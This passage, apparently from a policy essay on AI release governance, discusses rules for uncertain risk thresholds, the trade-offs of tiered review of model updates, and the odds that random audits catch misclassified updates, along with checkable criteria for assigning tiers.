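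A criterion should therefore include a rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI applied its Critical rules to Astra as soon as it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording in August treated a figure just below the threshold as under it. OpenAI's approach will sometimes delay a safe model, but it gives the company a reason to improve its measurements, because it needs better evidence to move a model out of the stricter category.

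Stricter review for riskier models would keep the number of hard decisions small, so reviewers could spend weeks on each. The software surveys mildly support this, because they linked poor performance to approval of every change, not just high-risk ones. No study has compared tiered and uniform review of AI models.

A tiered system fails when a dangerous model is put in the lower tier, much as Boeing and the FAA treated MCAS as a small change. Random checks can reveal such mistakes, but reviewers must check many updates to have a good chance of finding one. Suppose a developer releases 50 minor updates in a year and wrongly classifies two of them as low risk. If reviewers fully review five updates chosen at random, they have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. Reviewing 25 raises the chance to 76%, but that is half of all updates, which removes most of the benefit of tiers.

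Developers can make misclassification less likely by basing the tiers partly on facts that can be checked without predicting how a model will behave. For example, a reviewer can establish in an afternoon whether the model can reach the internet, whether it can change the code that trains its successor, and whether the developer plans to publish its weights.
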